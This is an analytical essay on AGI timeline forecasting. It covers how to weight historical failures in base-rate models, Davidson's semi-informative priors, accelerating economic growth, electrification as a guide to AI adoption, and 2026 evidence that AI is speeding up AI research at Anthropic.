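With N = 300, ignoring the years before 1956 raises the forecast by a third to a half compared with the weighted versions, while counting all years equally lowers it by a factor of more than ten. When the first-trial probability is 1/1000, ignoring the early years makes even less difference, because a forecaster who already expects a very long wait learns little from another 200 failures.

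Counting cases per unit of activity gives older years less weight, as discounting does, but the weights follow estimated activity instead of falling at a fixed rate. If population is the measure of activity, 1900 counts for nearly a third of an average year since 1956, because the world had about 1.6 billion people in 1900 and has averaged about 5 billion since 1956. Exponential discounting that gave 1956 full weight would need a half-life of roughly 95 to 150 years to give the years before 1956 the same total weight.

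A forecaster can get the same results without counting ancient history. With one virtual success, only the sum N + n matters, so adding 139 early failures is the same as starting in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/439. A low initial estimate can therefore already account for the early failures, in which case counting them separately would use the same evidence twice.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

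The first-trial probability is the most influential input, and it cannot be estimated by counting past attempts at AGI. Davidson looks at four reference classes and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value.

The most heavily weighted class is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. A supplement to the forecast, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists past advances in science and technology. In 1900, for example, treatments for infections came mostly from folk medicine, and by 1962 most of today's classes of antibiotics were on the market. The advances took 78 years on average, which would suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. The supplement then divides the estimate by about three, mainly because the list contains only successes. The result, 1/300, implies a 25% chance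 of success in the first hundred years of effort.

Another class consists of developments that transformed work and society. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* suggests two good candidates: the Neolithic Revolution, which brought farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two events in about 10,000 years is a rate of 0.02% a year. But if such events are more likely in years with more technological progress, the rate for a modern year is much higher.

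Weighted by French income, the years from 5000 BC to 2020 amount to 203 modern years, which include the Industrial Revolution but not the start of farming. One event in 203 modern years is about 0.5% a year, roughly 35 times the rate per calendar year. Davidson's own calculation counts both events and gives 1/130 as an upper limit on AGI's first-trial probability, since AGI in particular is less likely than some transformative development. The summary of the forecast gives the corresponding limit as 9% by 2036. Davidson gives this class only some weight because it has just two examples, and neither clearly matches AGI in importance.

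The remaining classes should get less weight. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year of research, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. Other technologies that scientists are now trying to develop provide another upper limit, because if they all had a first-trial probability above 1/100, the same method would predict more breakthroughs than seem plausible.

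### Researcher-years and computation

Counting by calendar year ignores the size of the research effort. Davidson nonetheless rejects the obvious alternative, which is to count each researcher-year as one trial. When the number of researchers grows exponentially, a few recent years contain most of the trials. According to notes to the version published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, this would concentrate the chance of AGI in a period of about 20 years, which is too precise for someone who doesn't know how much effort AGI needs.

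Davidson instead defines a trial as a 1% increase in all the researcher-years so far. The definition follows from a common economic model of research:

progress per year = δ × number of researchers × Aᵠ

A is the level of technology, δ is a constant, and φ, which is below 1, describes how past progress affects later research. Adding up progress over time shows that A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years. Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by a fixed percentage, which is 2.01% if φ = 0.5. If each 1% increase in A has the same chance of leading to AGI, so does each 1% increase in R.

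Under this definition, a field that grows steadily has the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field has more. The typical American research field grew by 4.3% a year and AI by about 11%, judging by the number of published papers, so a year of AI research counts as roughly 2.5 typical years. The 64 years to 2020 become 160 trials, the next 16 become 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to about 8%. The forecast only doubles with 2.5 times as many trials because faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances.

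The growth rate is itself uncertain. Davidson's sources range from 3% to 21% a year, which gives forecasts from 3.2% to 11%.

The other version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. To compare computation with research, Davidson assumes that one doubling of total researcher-years is worth five doublings of computation. A typical field takes about 16 years to double its total researcher-years, so each doubling of computation counts as about 3.3 years in a typical field, and each tenfold increase as about 11.

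The count starts with one dollar's worth of computation in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by a factor of 10¹¹, and the largest training run, for the language model GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million. Together these amount to nearly 18 tenfold increases in computation. Davidson assumes that by 2036 the price will fall another hundredfold and spending on the largest run will reach either $100 million or $100 billion. The next table converts all the versions into typical research years, using the central first-trial probability of 1/300.

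| Measure of activity | Failed trials by 2020 | Trials from 2021 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 160 | 40 | 8% |
| Computation, $100 million | 193 | 37 | 7% |
| Computation, $100 billion | 193 | 69 | 12% |

The lower spending figure was soon out of date. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

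Davidson's central estimate for the computation version is 15%. This is higher than the table suggests because half the weight goes to models that start counting much later, when a training run first used as much computation as a human brain performs in about two weeks. In those models, almost none of the work since 1956 counts as failed trials.

To combine the versions, Davidson gives calendar years, researcher-years and computation 30% of the initial weight each, and reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduces the weight of versions that put more probability on AGI before 2020. His final estimate of the probability of AGI is 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100. If AGI had not arrived by 2025, the 8% would fall to 4.6%.

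### Objections to counting trials

If each year has the same chance of success, AGI was as likely in 1957 as in any later year, though researchers could not have built it then. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argues that there is no clear-cut first trial and that the probability of success in later trials cannot be inferred from that of the first. Davidson accepts that assuming independent trials is unrealistic, but replies that it has little effect on the forecast.

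To support this, Davidson divides AGI into several independent parts that researchers must all complete. The yearly chance of success then starts near zero and rises for some decades. If the chance of success within the first hundred years is kept at 25%, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. If the parts must be completed in a fixed order, the yearly chance after fifty years is within a factor of about two of the simple model's.

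The reply works only if we don't know how many parts remain. These models use only the fact that AGI is unfinished, so only one part may be missing. In another calculation, with a first-trial probability of one half for each part, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one part remains, 4% if two remain and 0.8% if three remain. Evidence about how far AI has come can therefore affect the estimate far more than the model's structure does.

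Davidson deliberately leaves out all such evidence. The forecast is what someone might believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and since then heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. Davidson meant it as a starting point for forecasters to adjust, and they now have much more evidence to adjust it with, including the growth in the length of software tasks that AI models can complete.

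Critics can also object that the choice of exposure is arbitrary, since the central estimate ranges from 4% for calendar years to 15% for computation. Davidson replies in part that dividing a given measure more finely makes no difference. If trials are months instead of years, a 25% chance within a century requires a first-trial probability of about 1/3,600, and the forecast for 2036 is still 4.2%. This doesn't help in choosing between time, researchers and computation, so Davidson averages them. Past cases can't settle the choice either, because checking whether a rate is constant per unit of exposure requires several events, and there have been none for AGI.

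The weights for early years also rest on poor data. Davidson acknowledges that growth in the ancient world economy is hard to measure, and uses France partly because it has usable figures and was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. But even large errors have a modest effect. With N = 300, halving the 139 early trials to 70 raises the forecast from 3.1% to 3.6%, and doubling them to 278 lowers it to 2.4%. The agreement between the three measures is weaker support than it seems, because they all assume that a year's chance of success depends on population or economic growth. If ancient years offered nearly as much chance of a breakthrough as modern ones, all three would be wrong.

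## Does accelerating technology justify discounting history before computers?

Davidson's forecast gives the years before computers little weight because they brought little technological progress. Some forecasters go further and leave those years out, arguing that technology now changes too fast for older history to be a guide. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Technology has changed faster since computers than it did before.
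2. The event in question arises from technological change.
3. The chance of the event per unit of technological progress is roughly stable.
4. A year before computers therefore carries less evidence than a recent one.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If 1850 brought a tenth as much progress as a modern year, the event had a tenth of the chance of happening then, and its absence in 1850 is a tenth as much evidence as its absence in a modern year. But each premise holds better for some forecasts than for others, and the argument only justifies giving old years less weight, not ignoring them.

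### The speed-up that came with industry

The longest records of technological change are estimates of the size of the world economy. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, divides two million years of world output into three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and it grew about a hundred times faster than in the period before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that a new period might begin within a century, with a doubling time of days. A few months earlier, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a mailing-list message, had put that doubling time at between one month and four years. The forecast is very sensitive to how one fits the data because there are only two past transitions to extrapolate from.

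In Hanson's account, the last jump came with industry rather than computers, so 1900 and 2000 belong to the same period and should get the same weight. A year in the farming era would count for about a hundredth as much as an industrial year. The 6,800 years from 5000 BC to 1800 would then equal about 68 industrial years, and the 156 years from 1800 to 1956 would count in full. The total of 224 is close to the 220 that Davidson gets from estimates of economic growth.

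Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) replaces the separate periods with one continuous model, in which growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger. When fitted to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, the model implies that output becomes infinite, most likely around 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman considers this impossible and doesn't offer it as a forecast. A similar calculation from 1960 projected that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

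Roodman also checked how surprising each figure was, given only the earlier ones. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, while all four figures since 1990 were low relative to them. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century fell far behind the long-term trend. The economic record therefore shows a great acceleration that mostly came before computers.

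It is less clear how gradual the acceleration was. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found almost no support for the idea that growth sped up steadily from the start of farming. A single jump around the industrial revolution fits the data at least as well. Most of the ancient data are unreliable, and one widely used series for 10,000 to 400 BC seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

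The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this criticism of the data, and noted that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 could change the apparent pattern of growth. For example, if the recorded population doubled between AD 1 and 1500 but the starting figure was too low by that factor, true growth was only about 40% as fast. He still thought continuous acceleration more likely than several separate growth periods, because a model with separate periods has more parameters to adjust and fits the more reliable figures since 1500 badly.

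Both sides agree that growth is much faster now than before industry, so their dispute matters less for weighting old cases than it might seem. Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and reaches $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. That is 8.9 doublings in the first 11,800 years and 6.6 in the last 199. If each doubling counts as one unit of progress, an average year before 1820 counts about 1/44 as much as an average year since.

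### Progress during the twentieth century

The evidence for acceleration is much less consistent when we compare the decades just before and after computers. Gordon (2016) argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that the inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, changed life more than computers have. American output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.6% from 1970 to 2014.

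*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares growth with the research effort behind it. Since the 1930s, the effective number of American researchers has risen by a factor of 23, while research productivity, the growth each researcher produces, has fallen by a factor of 41. Sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

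Depending on the measure, an old year deserves either much less weight than a recent one or somewhat more.

| Measure of activity | Change over time | Weight of an old year relative to a recent one |
|---|---|---|
| American researchers, 1930s to 2010s | Up by a factor of 23 | 0.04 |
| American productivity growth, 1930s to 2010s | Down by a factor of 1.8 | 1.8 |
| American output per hour, 1920–1970 and 1970–2014 | From 2.8% to 1.6% a year | 1.7 |

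The measures also imply different discount factors. The number of researchers grew by about 4.3% a year, so if every researcher-year offers the same chance of the event, a year's weight halves with every 16 years further back. If the chance depends on economic growth instead, there is little reason to discount within the twentieth century. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes growth as roughly constant since 1900.

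Productivity figures may miss improvements that nobody pays for, so a count of inventions is a useful check. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) compare the text of American patents from 1840 to 2010 and count a patent as a breakthrough if it differs from earlier patents but resembles many later ones. The number of breakthroughs per person rose in three waves, in the mid to late nineteenth century, in the 1920s and 1930s, and after 1980. The latest wave supports the view that computers sped up invention, but the earlier ones show that fast change also happened before computers.

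The premise is much stronger for computing itself. Computation has become vastly cheaper since 1956, and the length of software tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling within months. A forecaster should therefore measure progress in the field that could produce the event. Decades without computers bring almost no progress toward a new AI capability, but they may bring a great deal toward a new vaccine or a cheaper battery.

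### Why lists of inventions crowd towards the present

People who argue that change is accelerating often point to lists of major inventions, in which the gaps shrink towards the present. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) combined thirteen lists of turning points from the Big Bang to modern times. Its milestones also get closer together, but this could be because people remember recent events better.

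A list of important inventions can show acceleration even if the pace of invention never changed. Suppose that ten appear every decade, and that the chance of a modern list including an invention halves with every century of age. The list will include ten from the latest decade, five from the decade a century earlier and two or three from the decade a century before that, so the rate of invention will seem to have doubled every hundred years. The same happens if someone picks a similar number of milestones from the last hundred years, the last thousand and the last ten thousand. The gaps between milestones then shrink towards the date of compilation, so someone making the list in 1900 would have found the fastest change around 1900.

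Modis found that an S-shaped curve fitted the milestones better than an exponential one, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked.

In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, Huebner (2005) took innovations from a reference book with more than 7,000 entries and divided each year's count by world population. He found a peak in 1873 and a decline from then on. World population more than quadrupled over that period, so the yearly count could have risen substantially while the count per person fell. A bias towards recent inventions would not produce this decline, but undercounting them may have contributed to it, because an invention's importance can take decades to become clear.

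These lists are therefore weak evidence for or against acceleration. As with tornado counts, a forecaster first has to separate real change from apparent drift. One way is to apply the same definition to every period, as Kelly and colleagues do with patents.

### Events that depend only partly on technology

Even where technology has sped up, an old year loses weight only to the extent that technology causes the event. Suppose a share s of the event's present yearly chance comes from technological change and the rest from causes that have not sped up. If technology in the old year moved at a fraction p of its present pace, then

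weight of the old year = s × p + (1 − s)

With p = 1/44, the average for years before 1820, the weights are:

| Share of the chance that comes from technological change | Weight of an old year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 10% | 90% |

If just a tenth of the chance has nothing to do with technology, the old year's weight rises fivefold. A forecaster therefore needs to be confident that almost nothing besides technology affects the chance before discounting old years heavily.

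The arrival of a technical capability comes closest to meeting this condition. In 1850, no one could have built a chess program that could beat a world champion, whatever the politics of the time, so the lack of one then is no evidence of how hard the problem was once computers existed.

How fast a technology spreads depends partly on wealth, training and the equipment people already own. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) study 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Adoption was already speeding up long before computers, so the acceleration is more a long trend than a break. The average of past lags would overestimate the lag for a new technology, but a forecaster who dropped older cases such as steamships and telegraphs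 would have little data left to estimate the trend.

Part of the trend toward faster adoption may come from when the data end. A record that stops in 2003 cannot include a lag of more than 13 years for a technology invented in 1990. Countries that took longer are missing, which makes recent adoption look faster than it was.

### Electrification as a guide to AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that old technologies are still a good guide to how AI will spread. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Methods can improve in months, but people, organisations and institutions limit the speed of adoption. They therefore expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades, as those of electricity did.

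Their account of electrification draws on the economic historian Paul David. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many early adopters replaced a central steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when factories put a separate motor on each machine, which let managers arrange the floor around the flow of work. That required new buildings and workers with different skills, and the benefits took about forty years to show in productivity.

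Narayanan and Kapoor add that mistakes in fields such as medicine can do serious harm, so hospitals and regulators want evidence that a new system is safe before relying on it, and some of that evidence comes only from experience. They also distinguish trying AI from relying on it. In a survey from August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

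The strongest reply is that AI can do some of the work of adoption. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, or learn a procedure from the documents the firm gives its staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself. AI also reaches most users through computers they already have. And some of the most important effects don't require adoption across the economy, because an AI company can use its newest model in its own research before anyone else has access to it. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that staff at Anthropic, a leading AI company, informally report that its internal models speed up their work about twelvefold.

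This reply is convincing for software research, where a program can often check the result and the developer can change its own procedures. It is weaker for hospitals and courts, where legal liability and the need for long trials would remain even if the AI were excellent. Electrification should therefore count for a good deal in forecasting when AI will make most medical decisions, but for little in forecasting when AI companies will automate their own programming.

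### How governments and companies respond

The timing of political responses depends even less on the pace of invention. In the United States, steamboats began commercial service in 1807, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, 31 years later. Federal regulation of railways began in 1887, 57 years after the first passenger line, and the first federal air safety law came in 1926, 12 years after the first scheduled airline. These cases are too few and too different for an average to mean much, but they show that the delay depends on accidents, lobbying and who holds power.

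The number of legislative sessions or serious accidents is a better measure of exposure for such questions. Congress could pass a law in a session in the 1880s just as it can today, so a nineteenth-century case can keep most of its weight. If accidents now happen sooner after a technology appears, laws may also come sooner, and the forecaster can account for this by counting cases per accident.

Companies respond to competition and public pressure, which existed long before computers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that outside researchers inside the company at the time were finding that its own progress had sped up. To forecast whether companies will slow down voluntarily, it makes sense to look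 at other industries where slowing down would have lost firms their lead, however old the examples are.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Assuming that the chance per unit of progress is stable requires defining a unit. If AI does part of the research, each human researcher gets more done in a year, so the chance per researcher-year rises even if the chance per unit of progress stays the same.

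There is now direct evidence of such a change. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

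| Quantity | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Overall speed-up | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Speed-up on Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Speed-up when models from all developers are included | 1.4 |
| Share of the current speed-up due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, and found no bottleneck to progress. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

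The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The benchmark figure also has several possible explanations. METR notes that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later improvement, and that progress may be slower on messy tasks that are hard to grade. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models make it untenable to claim a single jump in capability with no change in pace before or after it, though someone who saw only the public models could argue for one.

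Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated progress, which is met roughly when AI progresses twice as fast as its earlier sustained rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might soon meet the accelerated-progress threshold, but Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had.

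Cotra explains why doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. A model's capability depends on training computation and on better algorithms, which make each unit of computation go further. If the two contribute growth rates c and a, and c doesn't change, doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of

[2(c + a) − c] / a = 2 + c/a

Algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of 3 if algorithms and computation contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contribute twice as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Algorithmic progress needs both researchers and computation for experiments. If they matter equally and computation for experiments is fixed, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which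 raises Cotra's estimate of the labour increase needed today to a factor of about 10.

If AI multiplied each researcher's labour by ten but only about doubled the pace of progress, a researcher-year from 2020 would count for about a tenth of one today when measured by labour, and a calendar year from 2020 would count for about half of one today when measured by progress. A forecaster would then underestimate the chance of the event by treating AI-assisted researcher-years as ordinary ones, and overestimate it by multiplying that chance by ten.

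### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

A doubling in pace does not show that the pace will keep rising. Bloom and colleagues measure how quickly ideas get harder to find with a number β, the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1% improvement in technology. If each 1% improvement also increases the amount of research effort by κ%, because better AI does more of the research, then

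growth rate of technology ∝ (level of technology)^(κ − β)

Growth speeds up if κ is larger than β and slows down if κ is smaller. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 0.2 for computer chips and 3.1 for the American economy, so the feedback is far easier to sustain in a field like chips than across the whole economy. METR's evidence comes from a single company and covers about a year, so we can't infer κ or β for AI research from it.

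FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* raises a related objection to models in which AI makes the whole economy grow explosively, which is that their results are very sensitive to the returns to additional inputs. If those returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually settles down, and if they increase slightly, output grows toward infinity. This is a good reason not to extrapolate the feedback indefinitely, but it matters less for the next year or two, because even with β somewhat above κ, progress could be very fast for a while before it slowed.

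These models also show how the assumption of a stable chance per unit of progress could fail in either direction. If AI needs only one more improvement to reach a milestone, each unit of progress now has a much better chance of reaching it than in 1990, so the old failures are even less informative. If the remaining problems are unusually hard, the chance per unit may have fallen even as benchmark scores rose, which would make the old failures more informative than the assumption implies.

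### AI forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They now think AI will likely reach the level of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At roughly that level, a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

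As recently as August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest forecasts in the group, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Earlier changes were smaller and weren't all in the same direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated programmer, an earlier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly.

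The November forecast combines several methods, which give these dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
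| Toy model by Davidson, assuming that software progress feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's main model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree closely, but most of the methods rely on the same evidence from Anthropic, so they would all be wrong if that evidence were misleading. The February date is particularly doubtful. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the main model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. Any rival model that had given it 20% would now be favoured over that version by more than 5 to 1. Lifland and colleagues instead keep the unusual runs of the old model that happen to match, while acknowledging that they don't know why the model was wrong. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May makes the predicted dates later.

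These trend extrapolations use data only from the last few years. But Davidson's method shows that heavy discounting can't explain why the group expects so much in 2027. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 0.27% chance of AGI in 2027. Counting 2027 as two ordinary years, to reflect METR's estimate, raises this to 0.54%, and counting it as ten raises it to 2.6%. Even starting the count in 2021 and using Laplace's rule gives only 12.5%.

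The difference between AGI and a superhuman AI researcher can hardly account for a gap this wide. The forecasts for 2027 depend on direct evidence of what AI can already do and how fast it is improving. If that evidence is sound, it outweighs the base rate even when the count includes the years before 1956. Leaving out those years does not justify the forecasts if the evidence is unsound.

### Discarding failures and discarding successes

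Leaving out old years in which an event failed to happen raises its estimated rate. In Davidson's high-end case, with trials measured in researcher-years, starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 15% to 25%. Someone who expects AGI soon might therefore welcome a rule that ignores the earlier years.

Discounting history before computers can also remove the main historical reason to expect dramatic change. Farming and industry each transformed the economy before computers existed, so a forecaster who starts in 1956 counts neither transition. Hanson's suggestion of another, much faster period of growth depends entirely on those two transitions. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly raises the possibility of a shift to a still faster mode, given how much growth has already changed.

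Roodman's series contains one transition, to industry, in 15.5 doublings of world output. Counting farming as another transition would inflate the rate, because the series begins with the start of farming. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019, and at that pace it would double about 2.6 times in fifty years. The table gives rough estimates of the chance of another transition within those fifty years under three ways of treating the years before 1820. The last column adds half a virtual event, because a record without any events would otherwise imply that another transition is impossible.

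| Treatment of years before 1820 | Share of the evidence from before 1820 | Chance in fifty years | Chance with half a virtual event added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight as later years | 98% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Weight in proportion to doublings | 57% | 16% | 22% |
| No weight | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Giving every year the same weight makes another transition look almost impossible, because thousands of slow years make up most of the count. Weighting by doublings counts each slow year as only 1/44 of a later one, but there are so many that they still provide more than half of the evidence. Without them, the forecast depends almost entirely on the prior, and is 18% if the forecaster adds half an imaginary event and 0% otherwise.

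Leaving out old years is a safe shortcut only when their combined weight is small compared with that of the newer cases and the prior. Their weight can be small for a computing capability, because there was almost no relevant progress before computers, but not for economic transformations, where the only clear examples are old.
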